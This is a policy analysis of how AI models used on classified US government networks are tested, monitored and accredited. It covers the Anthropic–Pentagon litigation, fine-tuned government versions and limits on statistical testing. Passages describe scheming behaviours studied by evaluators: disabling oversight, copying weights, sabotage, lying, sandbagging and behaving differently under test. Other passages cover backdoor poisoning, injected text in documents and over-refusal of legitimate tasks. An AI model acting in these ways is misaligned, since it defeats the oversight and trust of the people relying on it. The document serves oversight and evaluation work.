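If the developer changed only the usage policy, the government version is the same model as the public one, and the public model's test results should still hold, although users may ask it to do things the tests didn't cover. The same is true of a commercial model that a cloud provider copies onto a classified network with its safeguards intact.

If a government version has different safeguards, tests of the model alone still apply, but tests of the whole product, including the filters that catch harmful answers after the model has written them, may not. For example, Anthropic deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, and considered those protections when deciding that Sonnet 5.5 was safe enough to release. A government version with weaker protections would need a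 separate decision. That decision could well be favorable, since the users have clearances and there are far fewer of them, but it can't be based on the public model's result alone.

Fine-tuning is the hardest case. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* offers some evidence that skills survive even a drastic change. The researchers took an open-weight model that already had military training and altered it to refuse less. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2 percent. Tests of what a public model can do are therefore probably a fair guide to a version that refuses less. But this was one fairly small model, and the tasks measured military skill, not whether the model would deceive its users or exceed its instructions when working as an agent. Training aimed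 at one behavior can shift others, and only testing the new version can show whether it has.

Tests of a public model can also understate what the government version can do. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to interpret cybersecurity data better than its public models do, so Claude Gov might score higher on a hacking test. Error rates are uncertain too, because a model that refuses less attempts more questions, and tests of the public version don't measure how often it would have been wrong on the ones it declined.

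Unfavorable findings about a public model are more likely to hold for the government version than favorable ones. If the public model invents sources, the government version probably does too, unless the developer trained it specifically not to. But a public model's reliable refusal to write phishing emails is very little evidence that the government version will refuse, if the developer has loosened that version's refusals and its usage policy permits offensive cyber operations.

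## What can a developer see and stop once its model is behind an air gap?

Tests before release can't predict everything a model will do, so developers also watch their public models in use. On a classified network, they lose most of their ability to do this. The Pentagon treated Anthropic's supposed control over Claude as a threat to military operations. Anthropic went to court to show that it had no such control, and the case made public how much oversight it had lost.

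### What an air gap removes

On a commercial service, runtime safeguards are only the first step against misuse. When a classifier flags something suspicious, staff investigate. They can compare many requests from one account, which matters because someone planning a cyberattack can split the work into pieces that each look harmless. If staff find abuse, they can close the account and fix the weakness that allowed it.

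All of this depends on the traffic reaching computers the developer can access. On an air-gapped network, the traffic stays with the government. Classifiers can still run there, since they are only software, but their alerts stay on the network too. The developer has no accounts to close, because users log in to a platform that an agency or contractor runs. A fix can't be installed until someone on the government's side accepts it.

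Training is the only protection that stays fully in place when a model moves behind an air gap. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, mentions that Anthropic has disabled Claude from tasks such as making biological or nuclear weapons. If the developer leaves that training in place, a copy on a classified network will also refuse those tasks, even with nobody from the company watching. But the model can base a refusal only on the request and the documents it is given, and it usually can't tell from those whether an analyst has a warrant.

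### What Anthropic could see

The best evidence on a developer's access is the August 27 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which supports Anthropic's earlier statement that it had no "kill switch". Anthropic can't view the department's prompts, and it can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is in place. It can change Claude's behavior only by training a complete replacement, which the department must test and approve.

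Anthropic also can't read the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records. The scores could still be useful if an official on the network reads them, but the court didn't say whether anyone does. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

These facts come from declarations by two Anthropic executives, who wanted to show that the company was harmless. The declarations are still unusually good evidence, because the government runs the networks and had strong reason to contradict them, yet it offered no evidence against them and relied on one in its own argument about testing. The declarations concern Pentagon systems, and other agencies may have made different arrangements.

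Anthropic could see little even though it had a top-secret facility clearance, which the Pentagon's own security agency had granted after vetting the company for 18 months. Evidently, a company with a clearance can still have no view of what its model is doing unless its contract provides one.

Anthropic therefore depended on what others told it. Its head of public sector said that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. That may mean Claude worked well, or that customers didn't report failures.

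Asking how a model was used can count against its developer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals ruling at length, describes media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. According to the district court, the record doesn't show what the Anthropic executive was worried about, and the Pentagon identified nothing the company did to stop the use. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to the use. The Pentagon still cited the episode as a reason to consider the company a risk. Asking a partner is one of the few ways a developer that can't monitor a network can learn whether the customer is following its usage policy, and the episode gives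 other developers a reason not to ask.

### OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement

OpenAI claims to be in a much stronger position. It says that running and updating its own classifiers in the classified cloud will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon doesn't cross three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI's claim is more plausible for some violations than for others.

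A developer can most easily check where its model runs. If the weights stay in a cloud where OpenAI operates the safeguards, its staff would probably notice a plan to install them on a drone. But a weapon with a data link could take its targets from a model in a distant data center, so cloud-only deployment doesn't rule out fully autonomous weapons, as OpenAI claims it does on the grounds that they would need a model on the device. The D.C. Circuit describes autonomous warfare as a model identifying a target, deciding that it meets the criteria for attack and launching the strike, and none of those steps has to happen on the weapon. Cloud-only deployment does exclude weapons that must keep working when an enemy jams the link, which are probably a large share of fully autonomous weapons.

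Surveillance is harder to check. A classifier can detect a request to compile a file on a named person, but it often can't determine whether the person is American, how the agency obtained the data or whether a court approved the collection. On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language that bars "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, including "deliberate" tracking through purchased personal data. An analyst's intent rarely shows in a prompt, so someone would have to ask the analyst about it.

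OpenAI's cleared researchers might do that, but the company says only that they are "in the loop". They might read every flagged prompt or just advise on the settings. A clearance wouldn't entitle them to see a particular program's files. If they found a violation, they couldn't lawfully describe its classified details to uncleared colleagues, who may include the people who decide whether to end the contract.

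The contract's wording also limits what there is to verify. It permits all lawful purposes, and it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes to them won't weaken these terms. The published excerpts only partly support this. They include the date of the autonomous weapons directive where they cover its testing requirements, but the clause on human control refers to department policy without a date. The unpublished parts may be clearer.

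Anthropic had argued publicly that the contracts the Pentagon offered it wouldn't uphold Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI replied that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and that OpenAI's contract made this explicit. Yet the text OpenAI first published prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", which comes close to promising only to obey existing law. OpenAI announced stronger wording two days later, which suggests that this criticism had some merit. Amodei's private charge of "safety theater" was about the technical safeguards, not the contract wording. OpenAI's post was published before that charge leaked and doesn't answer it.

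OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, as with any contract. It also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, so it could presumably block some kinds of requests much sooner. But it may lose that power, because in June the White House told agencies to ensure that no company can block or degrade an AI system the military depends on. That instruction seems to cover a classifier that refuses an officer's request during an operation. OpenAI's account predates the instruction and doesn't explain how the two fit together.

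Google's and xAI's ability to monitor or stop their models on classified networks is unknown. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every AI lab the same terms it 
had, but the contract papers The Intercept has obtained so far don't show whether Google or xAI accepted them. The papers also don't show whether either company can read prompts, run its own classifiers or cut off service.

### The "operational veto"

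The Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with the company. The department's regulations assigned the risk assessment to its intelligence chief. Michael wrote that by insisting on restrictions beyond those in law, Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto". He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed a red line.

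Michael later said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. The district court saw this as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. A commander could reasonably object that a unit under attack might have to wait for the company to answer the call.

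The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold or alter access to a critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. The institute, a think tank, says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case.

The Pentagon abandoned its original technical argument during the California lawsuit. In a March 17 declaration, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the department feared Anthropic would secretly "poison" an update.

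The government also argued that Anthropic could do this whatever its contract said. The judge, Rita Lin, took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have avoided the designation by accepting the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms. The same argument applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI, because any developer could train a hidden behavior into its next model after signing any contract.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The law at issue, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read it as covering covert acts, not a company openly insisting on contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its statement that it didn't trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for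 criticizing it in public.

The government's behavior helped persuade her. Michael emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal, and officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, in sensitive areas.

### The appeals court's answer

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit can review designations under that law, and in April it declined to suspend this one while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court, which weighed financial harm to a single company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one.

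The 2018 law defines risk more broadly, covering "any person", not just an adversary, who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to "deny" or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave the disputed verbs their plainest meanings. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, quotes these meanings: to manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but on this reading a vendor's motives don't matter.

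According to the majority, a company could use training to manipulate a model that it can't reach. Bot Mutiny quotes Katsas as saying that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The department will need new versions of any model it adopts, and the developer decides what each new version will refuse to do. The majority added that Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. Courthouse News reports that the Pentagon cited refusals to its own staff and refusals at the CDC, which involved the commercial version of Claude.

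The majority is right that training gives a developer lasting influence, which remains even after the developer loses all live access. But this influence works slowly. The Pentagon decides when to install a new version, can test it first, and can keep the old one for a while if it dislikes the result. Testing should catch a new refusal on ordinary tasks more easily than a hidden behavior that appears only in rare conditions. Anthropic couldn't use a future model to stop an operation already under way with the current one.

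The influence isn't unique to Anthropic either. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks apply to any frontier model. Anthropic differed in refusing to accept a contract term, and the majority gave that refusal as the reason for the exclusion when it rejected the company's First Amendment claim.

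Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to CCIA, her dissent dealt entirely with the meaning of the statute, so her disagreement with the majority wasn't about whether training shapes future models. She argued that a vendor's openly declared limit isn't manipulation. The law lists "manipulate" after sabotage and malicious functions, which suggested to her that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation if it is "willing and able to enforce" limits that the department finds unreasonable.

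Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. Her warning fits OpenAI fairly well, because the company says it is willing and able to enforce its red lines. Accepting an "all lawful purposes" clause gives OpenAI some protection, but perhaps only while it and the Pentagon agree about what is lawful.

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to a contract dispute. Lin's ruling set aside one designation, and the other remains in force.

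On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, including one before the full court instead of the three judges who heard the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

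A win for Anthropic wouldn't put Claude back on the Pentagon's networks, because the department could still choose its vendors, as Anthropic told the court. The outcome matters more for other vendors, which have to decide how firmly they can hold the government to a usage policy without risking a designation themselves.

### Can a vendor enforce limits without a veto?

A vendor can enforce its limits inside a classified network only if it can also interfere with military operations. Both companies ran into this problem. To defend itself in court, Anthropic had to show that it couldn't interfere with a deployed model, which meant admitting that its two red lines were promises it had no way to check. To defend its contract in public, OpenAI had to claim a degree of control over its safeguards that Michael had found intolerable when he believed Anthropic had something similar.

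The dilemma is sharpest for live control, because the power to see what a model does is separate from the power to stop it. The Pentagon could, for example, let a vendor's cleared staff read Claude Gov's risk scores without letting them block prompts. The staff could then report a suspected breach to the department's lawyers, and the company could decline to renew its contract if nothing changed. But a private company would learn something about secret operations, and knowing about an embarrassing use would give it leverage even if it couldn't block prompts. The Pentagon's reaction to a single question about the Maduro operation suggests that it would resist this arrangement.

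Limits trained into the model are another partial solution. The vendor can disclose them in advance, the department can test for them, and the company cannot tighten them during an operation. They work best for content that a model can recognize, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. But the D.C. Circuit's majority counted built-in restrictions as evidence of supply chain risk, so a vendor that includes them without the department's agreement now takes a legal risk.

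Limits trained into a model work much less well when the legality of a request depends on facts outside the prompt, as it often does with surveillance of Americans. A vendor's cleared staff may not have those facts either. In such cases the department is usually the only party with both the information to recognize a violation and the power to stop it.

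## Does a security accreditation show that a model behaves safely?

A developer sees little of what its model does on a classified network, so the agency that runs the network does most of the checking. An official must sign an authorization to operate before staff can use the model there, and vendors like to cite these authorizations as evidence of trust. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in Washington that Claude had received "stringent security authorizations", and acknowledged in the same brief that Claude, like every AI model, can be inaccurate, behave unpredictably and be misused. These statements are consistent because an authorization to operate comes at the end of a security accreditation, which examines the computer system around a model much more closely than the model's behavior.

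### From category to signature

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, wrote the accreditation procedure that most of the government follows. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) divides the procedure into seven steps, starting with preparation, in which the agency following it decides who will do what.

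Suppose an agency wants to put a chat assistant on a secret network. Its staff first categorize the system by rating the harm from losing confidentiality (someone reads what they shouldn't), integrity (someone alters or destroys information) or availability (the system goes down). The assistant would rate high on confidentiality but might rate only moderate on availability if officers could manage without it for a day.

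The staff then select controls from NIST's catalog, Special Publication 800-53, which lists more than a thousand controls and refinements to them. NIST (2024) defines controls as countermeasures that protect confidentiality, integrity and availability or manage privacy risks. Agencies start from a baseline, the standard set of controls for each rating, and adjust it. An interagency committee publishes separate baselines for national security systems, drawn from the same catalog.

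Engineers implement and document the controls. If the model runs in a commercial provider's classified cloud, much of this work is already done, because the agency inherits the provider's guards, locks and network isolation.

An assessor then checks that each control is in place, works as intended and produces the desired results. NIST specified in an earlier version that this meant results "with respect to meeting the security requirements for the system", so the check doesn't cover whether a model gives good answers.

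A senior official then reads the assessor's findings, along with a list of remaining weaknesses and dates for fixing them, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It is normal for the official to sign off with some weaknesses still open. The official should weigh risks to individuals, other organizations and the country as well as to the agency, and could therefore justify rejecting a model because it makes things up. But the file would contain little evidence of how often the model does this.

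After accreditation, staff monitor the system, scan it for vulnerabilities, install patches and review proposed changes. A large enough change requires another assessment.

### FedRAMP, the Impact Levels and ICD 503

Different parts of the government run their own versions of this procedure. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves commercial cloud services for unclassified work, so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment. Its strictest baseline, FedRAMP High, has around 400 controls. The Pentagon's Impact Levels (ILs) start from FedRAMP's baselines and add military requirements. IL6, which covers classified information, adds a further set. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude received authorization for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 in June 2025.

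The intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503, which the director of national intelligence first issued in 2008. It replaced fixed technical requirements with the kind of risk decision that NIST describes, and it tells agencies to accept one another's assessments where they can. Reusing an assessment would make much less sense for a model's error rate than it does for encryption, which works the same way everywhere. A model that summarizes trade reports well at one agency may do badly with intercepted phone calls at another.

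A recent example from an unclassified service gives an idea of what an authorizing official gets to read. Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026) announced two additions to Claude for Government in July: Claude Code, which writes and modifies software, and Claude Cowork, which works directly with files on an employee's computer. Anthropic offered agencies audit logs that reveal tampering, a secure configuration guide, a formal notice of the change and, under a nondisclosure agreement, a summary of a penetration test, in which testers try to break in. It also offered usage records. These contain only metering data, so they can show how much an office used the model but not whether its answers were right.

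The announcement doesn't mention any test of how often the new products make mistakes or exceed their instructions. An official could look for that in the underlying model's system card, but nothing in the package Anthropic described would prompt them to. Going from a chatbot to an agent that edits files is a very large change in behavior, but under FedRAMP it counted as an addition to a service already running in an authorized environment, and it required a change notice.

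### What the controls catch and what they miss

An assessor looking at the assistant on the secret network would check that people without the right clearance can't open it, that encryption protects stored conversations, that the system logs who used it and when, and that engineers install security patches on time. These checks matter because an assistant that let one program's analysts read another program's files would be a serious security failure even if all its answers were correct.

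But none of these checks would catch a wrong answer. In computer security, information has "integrity" if nobody has changed or destroyed it without permission, even if it is false. A model can therefore invent a source for a claim about a missile test while the system works as accredited.

A security accreditation also doesn't show whether a model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with its user. An analyst who asks "Doesn't this convoy look like preparation for an attack?" may get a yes mainly because of how the question was worded, even when the access controls, encryption and logging all work correctly.

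It is even harder to show that a model behaves safely when it acts as an agent. Security controls help by limiting what an agent can reach. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, but it can still do the wrong thing within its permissions. For example, an agent with access to email and a shared folder might send an outdated target list to the correct officer, and the access rules would allow every step. The district court noted that a model is more likely to depart from its trainers' goals when it acts with little or no human supervision.

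One control in the catalog, SI-15 on output filtering, comes close to addressing this problem. It calls for checking that a program's output is consistent with the expected content. NIST had attacks in mind, such as tricking a database into returning more than it should, and none of its standard baselines includes the control. An agency could add it for a language model, but someone would then have to define the expected content of an answer to an open question.

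Accreditation does support behavioral testing, because controls on access and configuration make it much more likely that the model people use is the one the testers saw. Without those controls, someone could swap the model's files after the tests, and the results would no longer apply. The logs also help investigators work out later what the model did.

### NIST's controls for AI

NIST has been working since 2025 on overlays for AI, which are sets of controls adjusted for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed use cases: language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. (The project isn't about machines smarter than people. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and NIST renamed the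 project three weeks later.)

Progress has been slow. NIST hoped to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January NIST (2026) released an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as software that reviews résumés or decides on loans. As of October 20, the project's page listed nothing newer, and no draft for language models or agents. So an agency accrediting a chat assistant this year has had to adapt the general catalog itself or rely on any unpublished guidance from the classified community.

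The finished overlays will probably not cover model behavior in much depth either. They focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the controls manage risks to AI with methods "similar to those required for any type of software". These methods work well against some threats, such as an intruder stealing or altering a model's weights. They are weaker against a developer that poisons its own model, which the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic, because the altered weights would arrive through the proper channel with the correct paperwork.

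### How the Pentagon tests a new Claude model

In a behavioral evaluation, testers give a model inputs and judge what it does. The best public account of how the Pentagon runs these evaluations comes from Anthropic's lawsuit in California. Besides running security tests, the department and its cloud providers compare each new model's answers with baselines and with human answers, without Anthropic's supervision.

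Testing the model independently of its developer is a strength, because a developer has a commercial reason to choose tests its model will do well on and doesn't know military work from the inside. Comparing the model with people is also sensible, because the usual alternative is an analyst who also misreads some reports.

The account comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. In its appeal brief, Anthropic called the government's process "rigorous and multilayered". The company had a motive to praise it, because thorough testing makes it less plausible that Anthropic could sabotage the military through a new model. The government also relied on the declaration, so the basic facts are probably right. But the court's summary doesn't include the number of prompts, a pass mark, or whether the department has ever rejected a model. It also doesn't indicate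 whether the tests cover Claude acting as an agent, where mistakes are likely to matter most.

Emil Michael's memo against Anthropic made the tests part of the legal argument. He warned of hidden biases and of "drift", meaning that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. The court answered that a deployed model is static and can't degrade on its own, and that the government never explained in its record why testing before deployment would fail to identify either problem.

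That finding concerned the government's evidence, and it falls well short of showing that the tests would catch these problems, especially a bias that appears only in rare circumstances. A model that never changes can also give worse answers over time if the work changes. For example, a model trained before a war began won't have the names of units formed during it unless someone supplies them.

At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said, "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government. Testers can only estimate how likely that is, and their estimate depends heavily on how many tests they ran.

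### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose testers give a model 3,000 independent prompts and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^3,000. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. With any higher failure rate, a clean run would be even less likely. Solving for p gives about 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, so the shortcut 3/n works for any reasonably large number n of tests without a failure.)

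If people sent the model 100,000 queries a day, a made-up but plausible figure for a large department, a failure rate of 0.1 percent would mean 100 failures a day. The real number could be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't rule out 100. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the testers would need about 300,000 results without a failure. At two minutes per answer, grading them would take a specialist 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work. Another model could grade much faster, but someone would then have to measure how often it makes mistakes.

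The bound holds only if the test prompts resemble real use. Suppose 1 percent of the prompts, in the tests and in practice, concern targeting. The tests then include only 30 targeting questions, and the upper bound for targeting alone is nearly 10 percent. At 1,000 targeting queries a day, that again allows almost 100 failures a day, so all the failures allowed by the overall bound could occur in the most dangerous work. Testers can fix this by oversampling the dangerous questions, provided they know in advance what those are.

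The bound also depends on the tests being independent. If the testers produced their 3,000 prompts by rewording 100 originals, and the model responds to rewordings of the same prompt in much the same way, the results provide little more information than 100 tests would, and the bound is closer to 3 percent.

Small error rates add up when an agent takes many steps. If each step has a 0.1 percent chance of failing and one failure spoils the task, a 50-step task fails about 5 percent of the time.

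A failure rate measured on ordinary prompts doesn't show how often a model would fail if an opponent searched for prompts that cause failures. This is a particular problem for intelligence agencies, which may use models to read documents that their adversaries wrote. One of those documents could contain text designed to mislead the model. An air gap doesn't prevent that, because the agency itself transfers the document onto the isolated network.

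Running 3,000 tests would very probably expose a model that failed on 1 percent of prompts, and many serious faults are at least that common. But the tests can't show that failures are rare enough to ignore when a whole department uses the model.

### Whose job is it to test behavior?

Defenders of accreditation reasonably reply that nobody designed it to judge behavior. When an agency grants a word processor an authorization to operate, it isn't judging the reports people will write with it. The military has other tests for whether equipment does its job. In developmental testing, engineers check under controlled conditions that a system does what its designers intended. In operational testing, the people who will use it try it in realistic conditions. On this view, it is unfair to fault an accreditation for missing sycophancy, because finding it is the purpose of other tests.

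A security accreditation assesses whether a system is secure, not whether the model behaves safely. The case for trusting a model on a classified network therefore depends almost entirely on mission testing, and the quality of that testing matters more than any list of authorizations.

Under the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, a system should do its intended job dependably and avoid "undesirable things" just as dependably, as Pistillo and Stix explain in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025). The second requirement covers much of what security accreditation leaves out. Guidance from the department's chief AI office recommends measuring how much confidence users should have in a model's outputs. The department's 2020 ethical principles require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended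 ways.

Turning these goals into tests is harder than stating them, because someone must define what counts as undesirable and how many times a model must avoid it before an official can call it dependable. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Pentagon to refine its frameworks and toolkits for responsible and generative AI, and called for an intelligence community standard on AI assurance under ICD 505, the agencies' AI directive. The intelligence agencies had not issued that standard as of October 2025. It is unclear whether they have since, and they could decide to keep some or all of it classified.

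Pistillo and Stix made detailed proposals for the new guidance in a paper for Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that people didn't intend. They want agencies to test whether a model will disable its oversight, copy its own weights elsewhere, sabotage a task, lie, or deliberately do badly on a test, among other things. They also propose control evaluations, which check whether the safeguards around a model would hold if it tried to get past them.

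Under their plan, agencies would run these tests first in developmental testing and again in operational testing. The operational tests would begin with unclassified information and limited permissions, then gradually move to higher-stakes work. If a model did something worrying, it would return to developmental testing. Agencies would write down the results they expected before testing began, so that nobody could lower the standard after seeing the scores. Until the new guidance arrived, agencies could write the same tests into prototype contracts, like those the Pentagon signed with four AI companies in 2025, and award a larger contract only to a company whose model passed.

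Setting the pass mark in advance is probably the most useful of these ideas, and it would help just as much with ordinary errors. The emphasis on scheming is more debatable. Pistillo and Stix concede that scheming by current models may not pose imminent dangers, and Apollo has an obvious interest in governments adopting the kind of test it specializes in. Some of the behaviors also matter less behind an air gap, where a model that tried to copy itself to an outside server would have no connection, though it could still sabotage work or lie. Deliberate underperformance is worse because it would invalidate the bound calculated above, which assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in the tests. A model that recognized a test might behave differently in use.

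Pistillo and Stix know of no evaluation, including their own, that can guarantee a model is reliable. They compare their method to a background check, which looks for reasons to distrust someone and may find none.

Testing also requires staff. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee realistic testing of major military systems, independently of the people buying them. In December 2024, the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He described the lost functions as redundant or nonessential and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

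The effect on language models is hard to judge. The armed services' own test organizations carry out most operational tests, and the director's office mainly supervises the largest programs, which wouldn't automatically include a chat assistant bought through a prototype contract. But the office was one of the few parts of the Pentagon with both the standing to contradict a program's managers about whether their system worked and a legal duty to report to Congress. It lost half its staff just before the department began buying frontier models in earnest.

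Hegseth's 2026 AI strategy treats both security authorization and behavioral testing as obstacles, but authorization is harder to skip. As far as the public rules show, no model can run on the network without authorization, though an authorized model can run after only a brief behavioral test.

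## Who outside the developer and the user agency evaluates these models?

An agency that has bought a model and wants to use it is a poor judge of that model, however carefully it tests. An evaluator outside both the agency and the developer has less reason to want a particular result. To be useful, that evaluator needs access to the deployed version, enough knowledge of the task to tell a good answer from a bad one, and freedom to publish so that others can check the work and act on it.

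An evaluator without a clearance can't access a model on a classified network, learn what tasks it is used for, or publish findings about it. A cleared evaluator can get the access and the task knowledge but still can't publish. Researchers outside government can test the public version on invented tasks, and how far their results apply to the classified version depends on what the developer changed.

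### The Commerce Department's evaluators

The main US government evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. (By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in keeping with the government's new term for AI.)

CAISI depends on developers' consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new agreements "support testing in classified environments".

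That provision matters because testers can ask classified questions only of a copy of the model inside a classified network. Anthropic's 2024 work with the Department of Energy suggests such tests are feasible.

CAISI said in May that it had completed "more than 40" evaluations, including some on unreleased models. One model may account for several of these evaluations. CAISI didn't say how many, if any, took place in a classified environment. The center's current page gives no count, so the May figure is the latest it has published.

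Developers often provide models to CAISI with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. A government version that refuses less may be closer to these models than to the public product. CAISI's findings could therefore be a better guide to the government version's dangerous capabilities than the developer's published refusal tests, but they wouldn't show how often it makes ordinary mistakes.

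Staff from other agencies can join the evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. NIST lists experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others, and had counted participants from more than 10 agencies by May. They can bring knowledge of classified work that a Commerce Department scientist may lack. But some come from the agencies that use the models, so CAISI is more independent of the developers than of the user agencies.

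NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) says on its page that its job is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It coordinates with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies on other evaluations. It presumably takes part in classified tests without running them.

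CAISI's freedom to publish is also in doubt. In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had restricted the center. *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) refers to reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing findings from its tests of frontier models. Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to let it publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

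CAISI has kept publishing some results. NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, both of which came out after the reported order. NIST has named no American model in the assessments it has listed since June. This is consistent with an order that covers only American models, but CAISI may have had nothing else ready. CAISI also still publishes its methods, including a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do a task, which is open for comment until February 2027.

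In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to the news website The Information, which cited a White House official. The official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might make testing more efficient, but it would also put the testers closer to the people who want the government to adopt AI quickly.

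### Executive Order 14409

President Trump gave the NSA a larger role in testing when he signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to develop a classified benchmarking process within 60 days. The benchmarks are fixed sets of tests for comparing models' advanced cyber capabilities. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

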